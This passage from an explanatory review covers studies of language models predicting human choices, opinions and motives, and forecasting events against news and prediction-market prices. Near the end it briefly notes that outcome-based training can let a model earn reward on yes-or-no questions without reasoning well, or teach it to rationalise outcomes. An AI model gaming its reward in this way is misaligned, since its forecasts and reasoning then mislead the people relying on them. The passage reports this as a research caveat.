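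When a second version of the task replaced sweets with electric shocks, people's rankings followed the rational accounts less closely. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.87 but with the rational accounts at no more than 0.74. The model therefore departed from those accounts in some of the same ways people did, which skill at puzzles alone would not explain.

### Survey opinions and choices

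Gambles are a narrow test of whether a model understands people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and the gambles from choices13k. They asked 45 models to predict how a group's answers to each question would divide among the options. The score is

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction from people's answers ÷ distance of an even split from people's answers)

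The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, an even split is 0.2 away from their choices. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is 0.1 away and scores 50, while one that predicts 95% and 5% is 0.25 away and scores −25. For the published scores, Hu and colleagues divided by the even split's average distance across each dataset, because its distance on a single question is zero when people split evenly.

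The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than predicting an even split. Larger models generally did better, but letting models reason for longer didn't meaningfully improve their scores.

The leading models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes, scoring up to about 60 on one set of American polls. They did worse on the gambles and on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence of a gap between values and actions in the models.

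However, the comparison does not cleanly separate what people say from what they do. Participants chose between gambles for real money, but in the dilemmas they only said what they would do. Saying they would divert an imaginary train is therefore another stated preference. The surveys and the choice tasks also differ in subject and in how familiar a model is likely to be with them. Journalists and pollsters often publish survey results, and a model may have learned from those reports how Americans tend to answer.

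### Variety in newer models

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored their predictions for both individuals and whole populations, using economic games played by people in more than 50 countries and a large personality survey.

Even the best models predicted individuals poorly. Given a person's answers to all the other questions in the personality survey, they predicted the remaining answer correctly at most 49% of the time. In games where people chose a number from 0 to 100, the best model's predictions were off by 17.7 points on average when it was given their earlier rounds.

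The leading general-purpose models' predictions also varied too little, with only 53% to 70% of the spread in people's answers. The missing variety matters most for unusual people. If answers follow a bell curve, about one person in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the average. A model with the right average but only 53% of the spread would produce such a person about once in 6,000 attempts.

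One of the games shows why skill at economic theory doesn't guarantee good predictions. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average. If everyone is rational and expects the same of others, they all pick 0. But if real players average 36, the target is 24. GPT-5.4 answered 95.6% of questions from an economics olympiad correctly but won 8% of its games against records of human play, while the older GPT-4.1 answered 78.4% correctly and won 17%.

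### A whistleblower's motives

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares how people and models explain a whistleblower's behaviour. In the main story, a doctor discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The doctor then keeps quiet, tells the clinic's compliance office, tells the authorities or goes to a newspaper. Readers rate 12 statements about the doctor's motives, such as "Dr Bauer wanted to help others", from 1 to 6.

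Wu and Shi compared models' ratings with those from two earlier samples of 125 and 742 people. When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did and his self-interest about one point lower. It also rated his wish to harm others 0.5 to 1 point lower. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, erred in the same directions, but by widely varying amounts.

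The models reproduced some of the human pattern. Like people, Gemma attributed the strongest wish to harm to a doctor who went to the press. It also judged a doctor who kept quiet less favorably than people did, so its judgments weren't uniformly favorable.

The difference was larger when nobody suggested possible motives. In an earlier study, 201 people had read a similar story about an insurance employee and explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Depending on what he did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or take revenge on his colleagues. Such a wish appeared in 0% to 1% of Gemma's answers. The tasks differed because Gemma had to complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". Another language model classified all the answers, but its classifications of the human answers agreed well with those of the original researchers.

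Gemma could recognise malice when the story included a reason for it. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma named a wish to harm in 55% to 93% of its answers. When they added a sentence about him moving an armchair instead, the figure stayed between 0% and 7%. In the earlier tests of advice, models likewise accounted for incentives mainly when a short scenario stated them.

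The characters are fictional, with no true motives, so the study can't show whether people or models interpret the characters more accurately. People may see malice where there is none. Even so, a researcher who uses Gemma to simulate human readers would get the wrong answer, as would a whistleblower who asks it what colleagues will think.

### What the model represents and what it reports

A model might give a low rating for malice because it barely represents the possibility internally, or because it learned in post-training not to report such a judgement. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these explanations by examining Gemma's internal state just before it gave each rating.

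They wrote four short texts about each of 70 everyday events, giving the person a different motive in each text. They used these texts to build a probe for each motive, a formula that estimates from the model's internal state how strongly the motive is present. They then put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing one. The table gives the results for the doctor who told the authorities.

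| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings of self-interest and the wish to harm did not differ reliably from the probe's internal readings, so there was little sign that Gemma suspected these motives without saying so. Its ratings of duty and concern for others were well above the internal readings. Gemma even rated the doctor's sense of duty higher than that of people in texts that explicitly gave duty as the motive.

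A probe can miss information that a network stores in another form, so a low reading doesn't prove that the model has no representation of malice. To check that the probe could detect malice at all, Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague, and the internal reading for that motive rose to about 1.

They also changed the model's internal state directly. They averaged its state over texts with a malicious motive and over texts with a kind one, then added part of the difference between the two averages. With a large enough change, the model rated self-interest and the wish to harm as highly as people did. But its rating of concern for others, which was already too high, also rose, and no single adjustment reproduced the human judgements.

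These internal measurements come from one model with 12 billion parameters. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect the Claude models in the same way, so it is unknown whether those models' similar ratings have the same origin.

### Where the idealised picture comes from

The training corpus is one possible source. Liu and colleagues suggest that authors and editors remove mistakes and faulty logic from books and articles, so models learn from a tidier record of human thought. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, add that text about a social group often comes from outsiders, and that survey answers in the corpus may be the ones respondents thought respectable. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them by changing the corpus.

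Models may also have learned from the way people idealise one another. That would fit the gambles, since people overestimate how rational others are. It fits the story about the whistleblower less well, because people who read it were more suspicious of him than the models were.

More direct evidence about post-training comes from *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which compared 120 pairs of open models, each a pretrained model and its post-trained version. The models had to predict 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale repeatedly tells a buyer whether a product is good, so the buyer has little reason to trust the messages until the seller acquires a reputation.

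The pretrained model predicted people's choices better than the post-trained version in 213 of the 235 comparisons that met the researchers' quality checks. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training rewards behaviour that people approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, while real players also retaliate and hold grudges. Tests with the same prompt format for both versions gave similar results, so formatting doesn't explain the difference.

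But the result reversed when the players had no history with each other. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The lottery result suggests that post-training alone didn't make models too rational about gambles, because that should have made their predictions worse. The models in these tests answered without reasoning, whereas Liu and colleagues found that models relied most on expected value when they reasoned first. Part of the error with gambles therefore probably comes from working out the best choice and assuming that people do the same.

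Hu and colleagues found another drawback of post-training. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions predictions got worse. Post-training teaches a model to favour one good answer, which helps only when most people give that answer. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers took the pretrained models' predictions from their internal probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages.

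Models can also match people's judgements but make different decisions. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a harmful habit such as heavy drinking. On a five-point scale, people rated that patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.42 on average, and models rated it at 4.43. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random. Reasoning brought most models' judgements of responsibility closer to people's, but not their decisions about the kidney. Hosseini and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to a stable moral commitment rather than poor understanding.

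Wu and Shi also tested the pretrained version of Gemma, but its ratings varied too little to show what role post-training plays in the whistleblower case.

### Training on records of behaviour

If text gives models an idealised picture of people, records of what people did might correct it. Marcel Binz and others tried this on a large scale with Centaur (2025), a Llama model further trained on a collection of psychology experiments called Psych-101. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Binz and others tested Centaur on participants and experiments it had not seen. Binz and others then claimed that it could simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

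Later tests of Centaur have given mixed results. In BehaviorBench, it reproduced 93% of the spread in people's answers, far more than the leading general-purpose models. It ranked second of 20 models at predicting populations but eighteenth at predicting individuals. In SimBench, it scored 8.54, while the same underlying Llama model with ordinary post-training scored 16.56. Centaur's training seems to have preserved the variety in human behaviour without teaching the model enough about which people would make which choices.

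Huang and colleagues trained two other models on a broader mixture of games, surveys and research summaries. The models' predictions of populations improved by 46% to 63%, and their predictions of individuals by 4% to 12%. The researchers tested the models on new examples from the same sources, so the gains may be smaller on data from other sources.

Wang and colleagues asked whether the small amount of data from a pilot study would be enough. They used an experiment in which 929 American adults played robbers who could attack one of two beaches or stay away. A queen announced where she had installed new security, and the players knew that she might be lying. They first stated how likely each beach was to be protected and then chose what to do. The data therefore link each player's stated beliefs to a choice that affected their bonus.

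Without extra training, GPT-4.1 almost always attacked the beach that it considered most likely to be protected. People did this 24.7% of the time. The model's behaviour was less coherent than theirs, so models do not always err by making people seem too rational. The model was also repetitive, producing 19 combinations of beliefs in 929 simulations, compared with 340 among the people.

Training on about 30 participants from one version of the experiment more than halved the rate of these attacks. Training on a quarter of the participants from all eight versions brought it to about 24%, almost exactly the human rate. All the trained models produced at least 200 different combinations of beliefs.

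However, the simulated data supported the wrong scientific conclusions. In the original analysis, 13 of 22 statistical relationships were significant. The best trained model reproduced 10 of them in the right direction, but also produced three significant relationships absent from the human data. A model can match how often people contradict their own beliefs without capturing why they do so.

Hullman and colleagues describe the same danger in larger studies. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human data had shown none. Hullman and colleagues recommend using human data to correct the models' answers. The simplest correction subtracts the model's error among people whose behaviour is known. Suppose that a model predicts that 70% of a large population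 will buy a product, and that it predicted 72% for a group of 500 people, of whom only 60% bought it. Subtracting the 12-point error gives an estimate of 58%. The correction works only if those 500 people are representative of the rest.

### Inferring preferences from text

An assistant that uses somebody's messages to work out what they want faces the same problem as the observer of the sweets. It has to assume something about how people choose, and a wrong assumption will distort what it infers.

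In the earlier example, taking a black sweet over one other sweet raised the chance that the person liked black sweets to 77%. If the observer assumes that people choose much more consistently, and so multiplies all the values in the formula by 3, the same choice raises the chance to 95%. If people actually choose much more erratically, and the right multiplier is a quarter, the correct figure is only 59%. A system that overestimates people's rationality will therefore become too confident and mistake accidents and oversights for preferences. For instance, it might conclude that an employee who never changed a default had chosen it.

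Most text also contains more statements than choices, and some statements, such as partisans' forecasts for the economy, poorly predict what the speaker will do. A model that learns what people want from such text may instead learn what they like to say they want. Ratings collected for post-training may have a similar problem, since Liu and colleagues suggest that raters judge a reply by what they expect of a model rather than by how a person would act.

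Models have not always predicted people's choices better after observing them for longer. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models predict the moves of players with motives such as greed or risk aversion. The best models were nearly as accurate as people, but they didn't improve over repeated rounds. Unlike people, they also failed to recognise a player's motive and use it to predict the same player's moves in a different game. Such an assistant might correctly predict a customer's next order without identifying whether the customer cares about price or quality.

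An accurate record of behaviour isn't always the right guide for a model. Liu and colleagues propose training some models to match how people behave and others to match what people expect of a good decision, depending on the purpose. A retailer forecasting sales needs to know that customers will buy things they had planned to avoid, but a customer who asks an assistant for help keeping to a budget wants it to follow the plan.

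## Forecasts made from news reports and from market prices

If language models rely too heavily on public statements, their forecasts should be less accurate, especially when officials or commentators have said that something is about to happen. Forecasts are also easier to check than judgements about a fictional doctor's motives, because the outcome eventually becomes known. Researchers have asked models thousands of questions about future events, such as whether a tariff will rise or a city will fall by a certain date. Some gave the models news reports, and some compared the models' answers with prices in markets where people bet on the same events.

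### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, define it for a single question as

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a new tariff a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the tariff arrives and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

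Beating a Brier score of 0.25 doesn't require much skill. If only 15% of the events asked about happen, a forecaster who answers 15% every time scores about 0.13 without reading the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) therefore compares models with a constant forecast of this kind on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The models were given only the questions. On events from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the constant forecast. This advantage is small, and one model's training data ran to January 2026, so it may have included some of the answers. Newer versions did no better than older ones.

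A prediction market is a harder comparison. Its traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 50% chance, she expects to gain 20 cents by buying, and purchases like hers raise the price. The price therefore reflects bets that people have paid for, and a trader who buys at 30 cents while thinking the chance is below 30% should expect to lose money. Similarly, fund managers' trades revealed more about a share than an analyst's published rating did.

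Among forecasting platforms, Polymarket uses real money, as Lee and colleagues note, but Metaculus and Manifold do not. Traders read the news, so even a real-money price partly reflects published statements.

### Ten news snippets

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested whether news improves models' forecasts. They collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold for January to July 2025, and removed trivial or personal ones such as "Daily coinflip". They drew 150 of the remaining 392 questions, with 25 in each of six subjects.

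GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question yes or no and stated their confidence. They answered once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news snippets from before that date as well. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Subject | Without news | With news | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 4 | 0 |
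| Sports | 52% | 59% | 3 | 1 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 2 | 2 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0 | 3 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0 | 3 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 1 | 3 |

News improved every model's forecasts in finance and worsened most models' forecasts in entertainment and technology. Across all subjects it made little difference, with 64% of answers correct without news and 62% with it.

The differences between subjects are uncertain because each subject had only 25 questions. One question changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points, so Claude's 12-point fall in entertainment amounts to three questions. All four models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with four separate samples.

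Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but accuracy is the safer measure here because some of the stated confidences probably referred to "yes" and others to whichever answer the model had chosen. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had always been at least 50% confident in its answer, its score could not have been worse than 0.34.

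### A tariff that did not arrive

A model was asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, it correctly answered no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. It then read headlines from late April and May suggesting that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, and changed its answer to yes with 65% confidence. Expressed as the probability of a yes, its forecast rose from 0.15 to 0.65, and its Brier score worsened from 0.02 to 0.42.

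The headlines may have accurately reported what people expected at the time, but the question was whether a government would put a policy into effect before a deadline. The first answer accounted for how slowly that tends to happen. Karkar and Chopra call the error "rumour overweighting".

News about financial markets caused a similar mistake. A model had correctly forecast that the S&P 500 share index was unlikely to be above 6,050 on June 13. It reversed its forecast after reading about record highs and strategists who had raised their targets.

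Karkar and Chopra chose these examples to illustrate types of error and did not count how often each type occurred. Like Li and colleagues, they sorted their questions by subject, so neither study compares announced events with unannounced ones. That comparison would test more directly whether models trust plans and promises too much.

Naming a report's source may do little to make a model more careful. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that added articles shift small models' forecasts by about the same amount whichever publisher is named.

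Models can also respond too little to news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) made 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items. For each pair, they compared how far the news item moved a model's probability with how far the human forecasters' combined probability moved over the same period. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their forecasts often moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. The same model could overreact to a headline about tariffs and underreact to more reliable news, since both errors come from misjudging how much a report should count.

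### Cities that did not fall by the deadline

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how slanted coverage of the war in Ukraine affects forecasts with deadlines. The study used 111 Polymarket questions from January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 asked whether one side would control a particular place by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy, such as negotiations and sanctions.

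Three models predicted the market price up to a week ahead. In the first version, they received only the current price and a description of the market. A second version added English-language news, a price chart, a map of the war and traders' comments, and a third also included Ukrainian military sources.

When the models had only the basic information, their week-ahead predictions on the territorial questions were too high by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The average overestimate rose to 3.4 points with the English material and fell to 3.2 when the Ukrainian sources were added. The increase from the English material was statistically clear for two of the three models.

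When the English material moved a prediction towards capture, the move was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. A fourth model, whose training data included the outcomes, was wrong about as often as the others, so the lack of outcomes in the training data can't fully explain the errors.

That error rate exaggerates the harm done by the news. Only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved yes, so most of the prices fell to zero, and an upward move would usually have been wrong whatever caused it. The average shift is a better measure, and it was only 1.4 points. Consistent bias accounted for only 2% to 9% of the models' total squared error. The market was biased in the same direction, overestimating Russian captures by 3.5 points.

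Khandoga and colleagues attribute the shift to coverage that focuses on offensives and leaves out Ukrainian analysis. Reporting bias could produce such coverage even if no reporter meant to mislead, because reporters have little to write about when a town stays in the same hands for another week.

Predictions whose reasoning cited Russian officials, the speakers with the most obvious motive to mislead, got the direction of the price right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the rest. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that this is because the models treated the officials' statements sceptically, as things that Russia "claims".

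By contrast, predictions that cited the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that publishes detailed accounts of the fighting, were right 50.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for other predictions. These are only correlations, and models may have cited the institute more often on harder questions. But they suggest that a model can discount a biased speaker and still be misled by what a respected source chooses to cover.

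English news did not do the same harm to diplomatic predictions, and it improved one model's. The Ukrainian military sources made two models' diplomatic predictions worse. Negotiations and sanctions consist largely of official statements, so news reports of those statements may be closer to the events the models were predicting.

Considering how a change would come about also helps in forecasting whether it will happen by a deadline. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a question about whether the website WorldAtlas would display "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, following President Trump's order to rename the Gulf of Mexico. In one attempt, Murphy's system found that the site used fixed map images rather than maps that update automatically, which it treated as evidence that the change might not come in time. Its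 probabilities varied widely across separate attempts, so it did not reason this way every time.

### Parity with superforecasters

Despite these errors, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. A benchmark called ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting platforms and are usually about single events.

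The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters were still ahead of models by 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. The institute reported likely parity sooner, in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

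The institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the systems from Cassi (p = 0.41), xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). This does not prove that they forecast equally well, and the institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty, and that adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

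Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected mainly to the old human baseline. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better than individuals. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, require little judgement about unfamiliar events.

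Metaculus has more recent human forecasts, which avoid the problem of a two-year-old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and its results suggest that the two sides are close. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. They had been ahead by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

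Developers also cite trading profits as evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Audited records of the trades would be strong evidence, because the system would have staked money on its forecasts. A founder's unaudited account is weaker evidence, because a start-up benefits when people believe such claims.

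### Comparing forecasters with the price

ForecastBench shows participants the market price for each market question, so they can do well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In August 2026, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how many forecasters had improved on the price, using ForecastBench's own scale:

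Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

On this scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. ForecastBench also adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
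| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did reliably better once he allowed for the number of tests, since a few of 527 forecasters would by luck appear to beat the market.

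The test is slightly harder than it sounds because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price shown to participants and somewhat more accurate. Only systems with web access could have looked up the newer price. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

The superforecasters did not clearly beat the market either. On the 57 market questions in their round whose outcomes are known, their Brier score was 0.083, better than the market's 0.100. Their result and Cassi's would each be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. Dominus considers that a fair way to judge them, because others had singled them out before his analysis. Neither result is significant under the stricter test he applied to all 527.

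*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tested whether a forecast contains information that the price lacks, even if the forecast is less accurate overall. It compared predictions made from the price alone with predictions made from the price and a forecast together. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding a model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by an average of only about 0.1% in relative terms. Models from 2026 added no more than those from 2024. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised the probability by about 9%, but only one round had human data. Vaticinus develops its own forecasting systems.

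At least one AI system has beaten the market price in a backtest, a test on past events that is meant to use only information from before they happened. Murphy's system scored 85.2 on ForecastBench market questions from late 2025, while copying the price scored 81.5. The four other leading systems in the comparison, including Cassi's, were statistically indistinguishable from the price. Murphy estimates that about 1.5% of the search results contained later information despite several filters.

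### What the text added and what the price added

A model forecasting less accurately than a market price is weak evidence that it treats too many reported statements as true. Traders have read the same reports, and some may know things that no report contains. Once the price reflects an announcement and the traders' doubts about it, even a model that interprets the announcement perfectly may not improve on the price's forecast.

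When ForecastBench's own models were given the market price, their forecasts were less accurate on average than the price itself. Trust in published statements could be one cause, and excessive caution could be another. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models given market data mostly follow it but give too low a probability to outcomes that are almost certain according to the market. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so this tendency hurts accuracy considerably there.

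Murphy's experiments separate the value of text from the value of the price. Without web search or the price, his system scored 68.7 on market questions. Searching the web raised the score to 77.1, but the system still did worse than the price alone. With both search and the price, it scored 84.2 before a final statistical adjustment, so each contributed something that the system did not get from the other.

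A system that relies on prices will tend to repeat the market's mistakes. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted American interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its own output, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast of an event the market also considered very likely is little evidence of better judgement.

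Many questions that matter to a model's users have no market. Someone who wants to know whether a supplier will keep a promise can't look up a market price, so the model has to judge the promise from text.

### Rewarding models for what happened

Developers can train a model on outcomes as well as text. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes this method for a 32-billion-parameter model. The model reasons about an event four times and gives a probability each time. When the outcome is known, a formula scores the four forecasts. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning behind the forecasts that scored better than the average of the four.

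Suppose a ministry announces that it will open a bridge by June, and a model makes four forecasts of the chance that this happens, giving 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% (all figures invented). If the bridge does not open by June, the forecasts' Brier scores are 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.41. Training on these scores would favour the reasoning that led to 50% and 30%. If the bridge opens on time, training would favour the reasoning that led to 90% and 70%.

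Over many announcements, the model scores best by forecasting the share that come true. In the earlier invented example, firms kept 92% of the pledges with a known outcome but only 54% of all pledges. If the training data included every outcome, a model that always forecast 92% would have an average Brier score of 0.39, while one that always forecast 54% would score 0.25 (lower is better). The difference, about 0.14, is the square of the gap between the two forecasts. A forecast that was too low by the same amount would increase the score equally, so training also discourages forecasts that are consistently too low.

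Training of this kind has improved forecasts in several experiments. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested several scoring formulas and found that every trained version had a lower Brier score than the original model on 965 new questions. The trained versions were also better calibrated, meaning events they gave a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time.

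*Do Your Own Research* (2026) applied the method to a model that searches for its own evidence, using more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. The model's calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, it did about as well as the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5.

These improvements don't show that the models learned to discount announcements, because a model can also improve its score by becoming less confident about everything. Researchers could test this by comparing the models' forecasts about official plans before and after training, separating plans that were carried out from those that were not.

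Outcomes are also an imperfect training signal. Lee and colleagues point out that they are noisy, so a forecaster who gives 90% to an event with a 10% chance will sometimes be rewarded. They add that a model can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without reasoning well, since a guess is often right. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome.

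When a bridge project is cancelled without an announcement, a forecasting question with a deadline can still leave a record that the bridge didn't open. If someone has asked whether it will open by June, the question has to be answered "no" in June, even if nothing has happened. This works only for events that someone thought to ask about and that an outsider can check. Forecasting platforms have many questions about wars, elections and sport, but few people would bet on whether a small company will keep its climate pledge.
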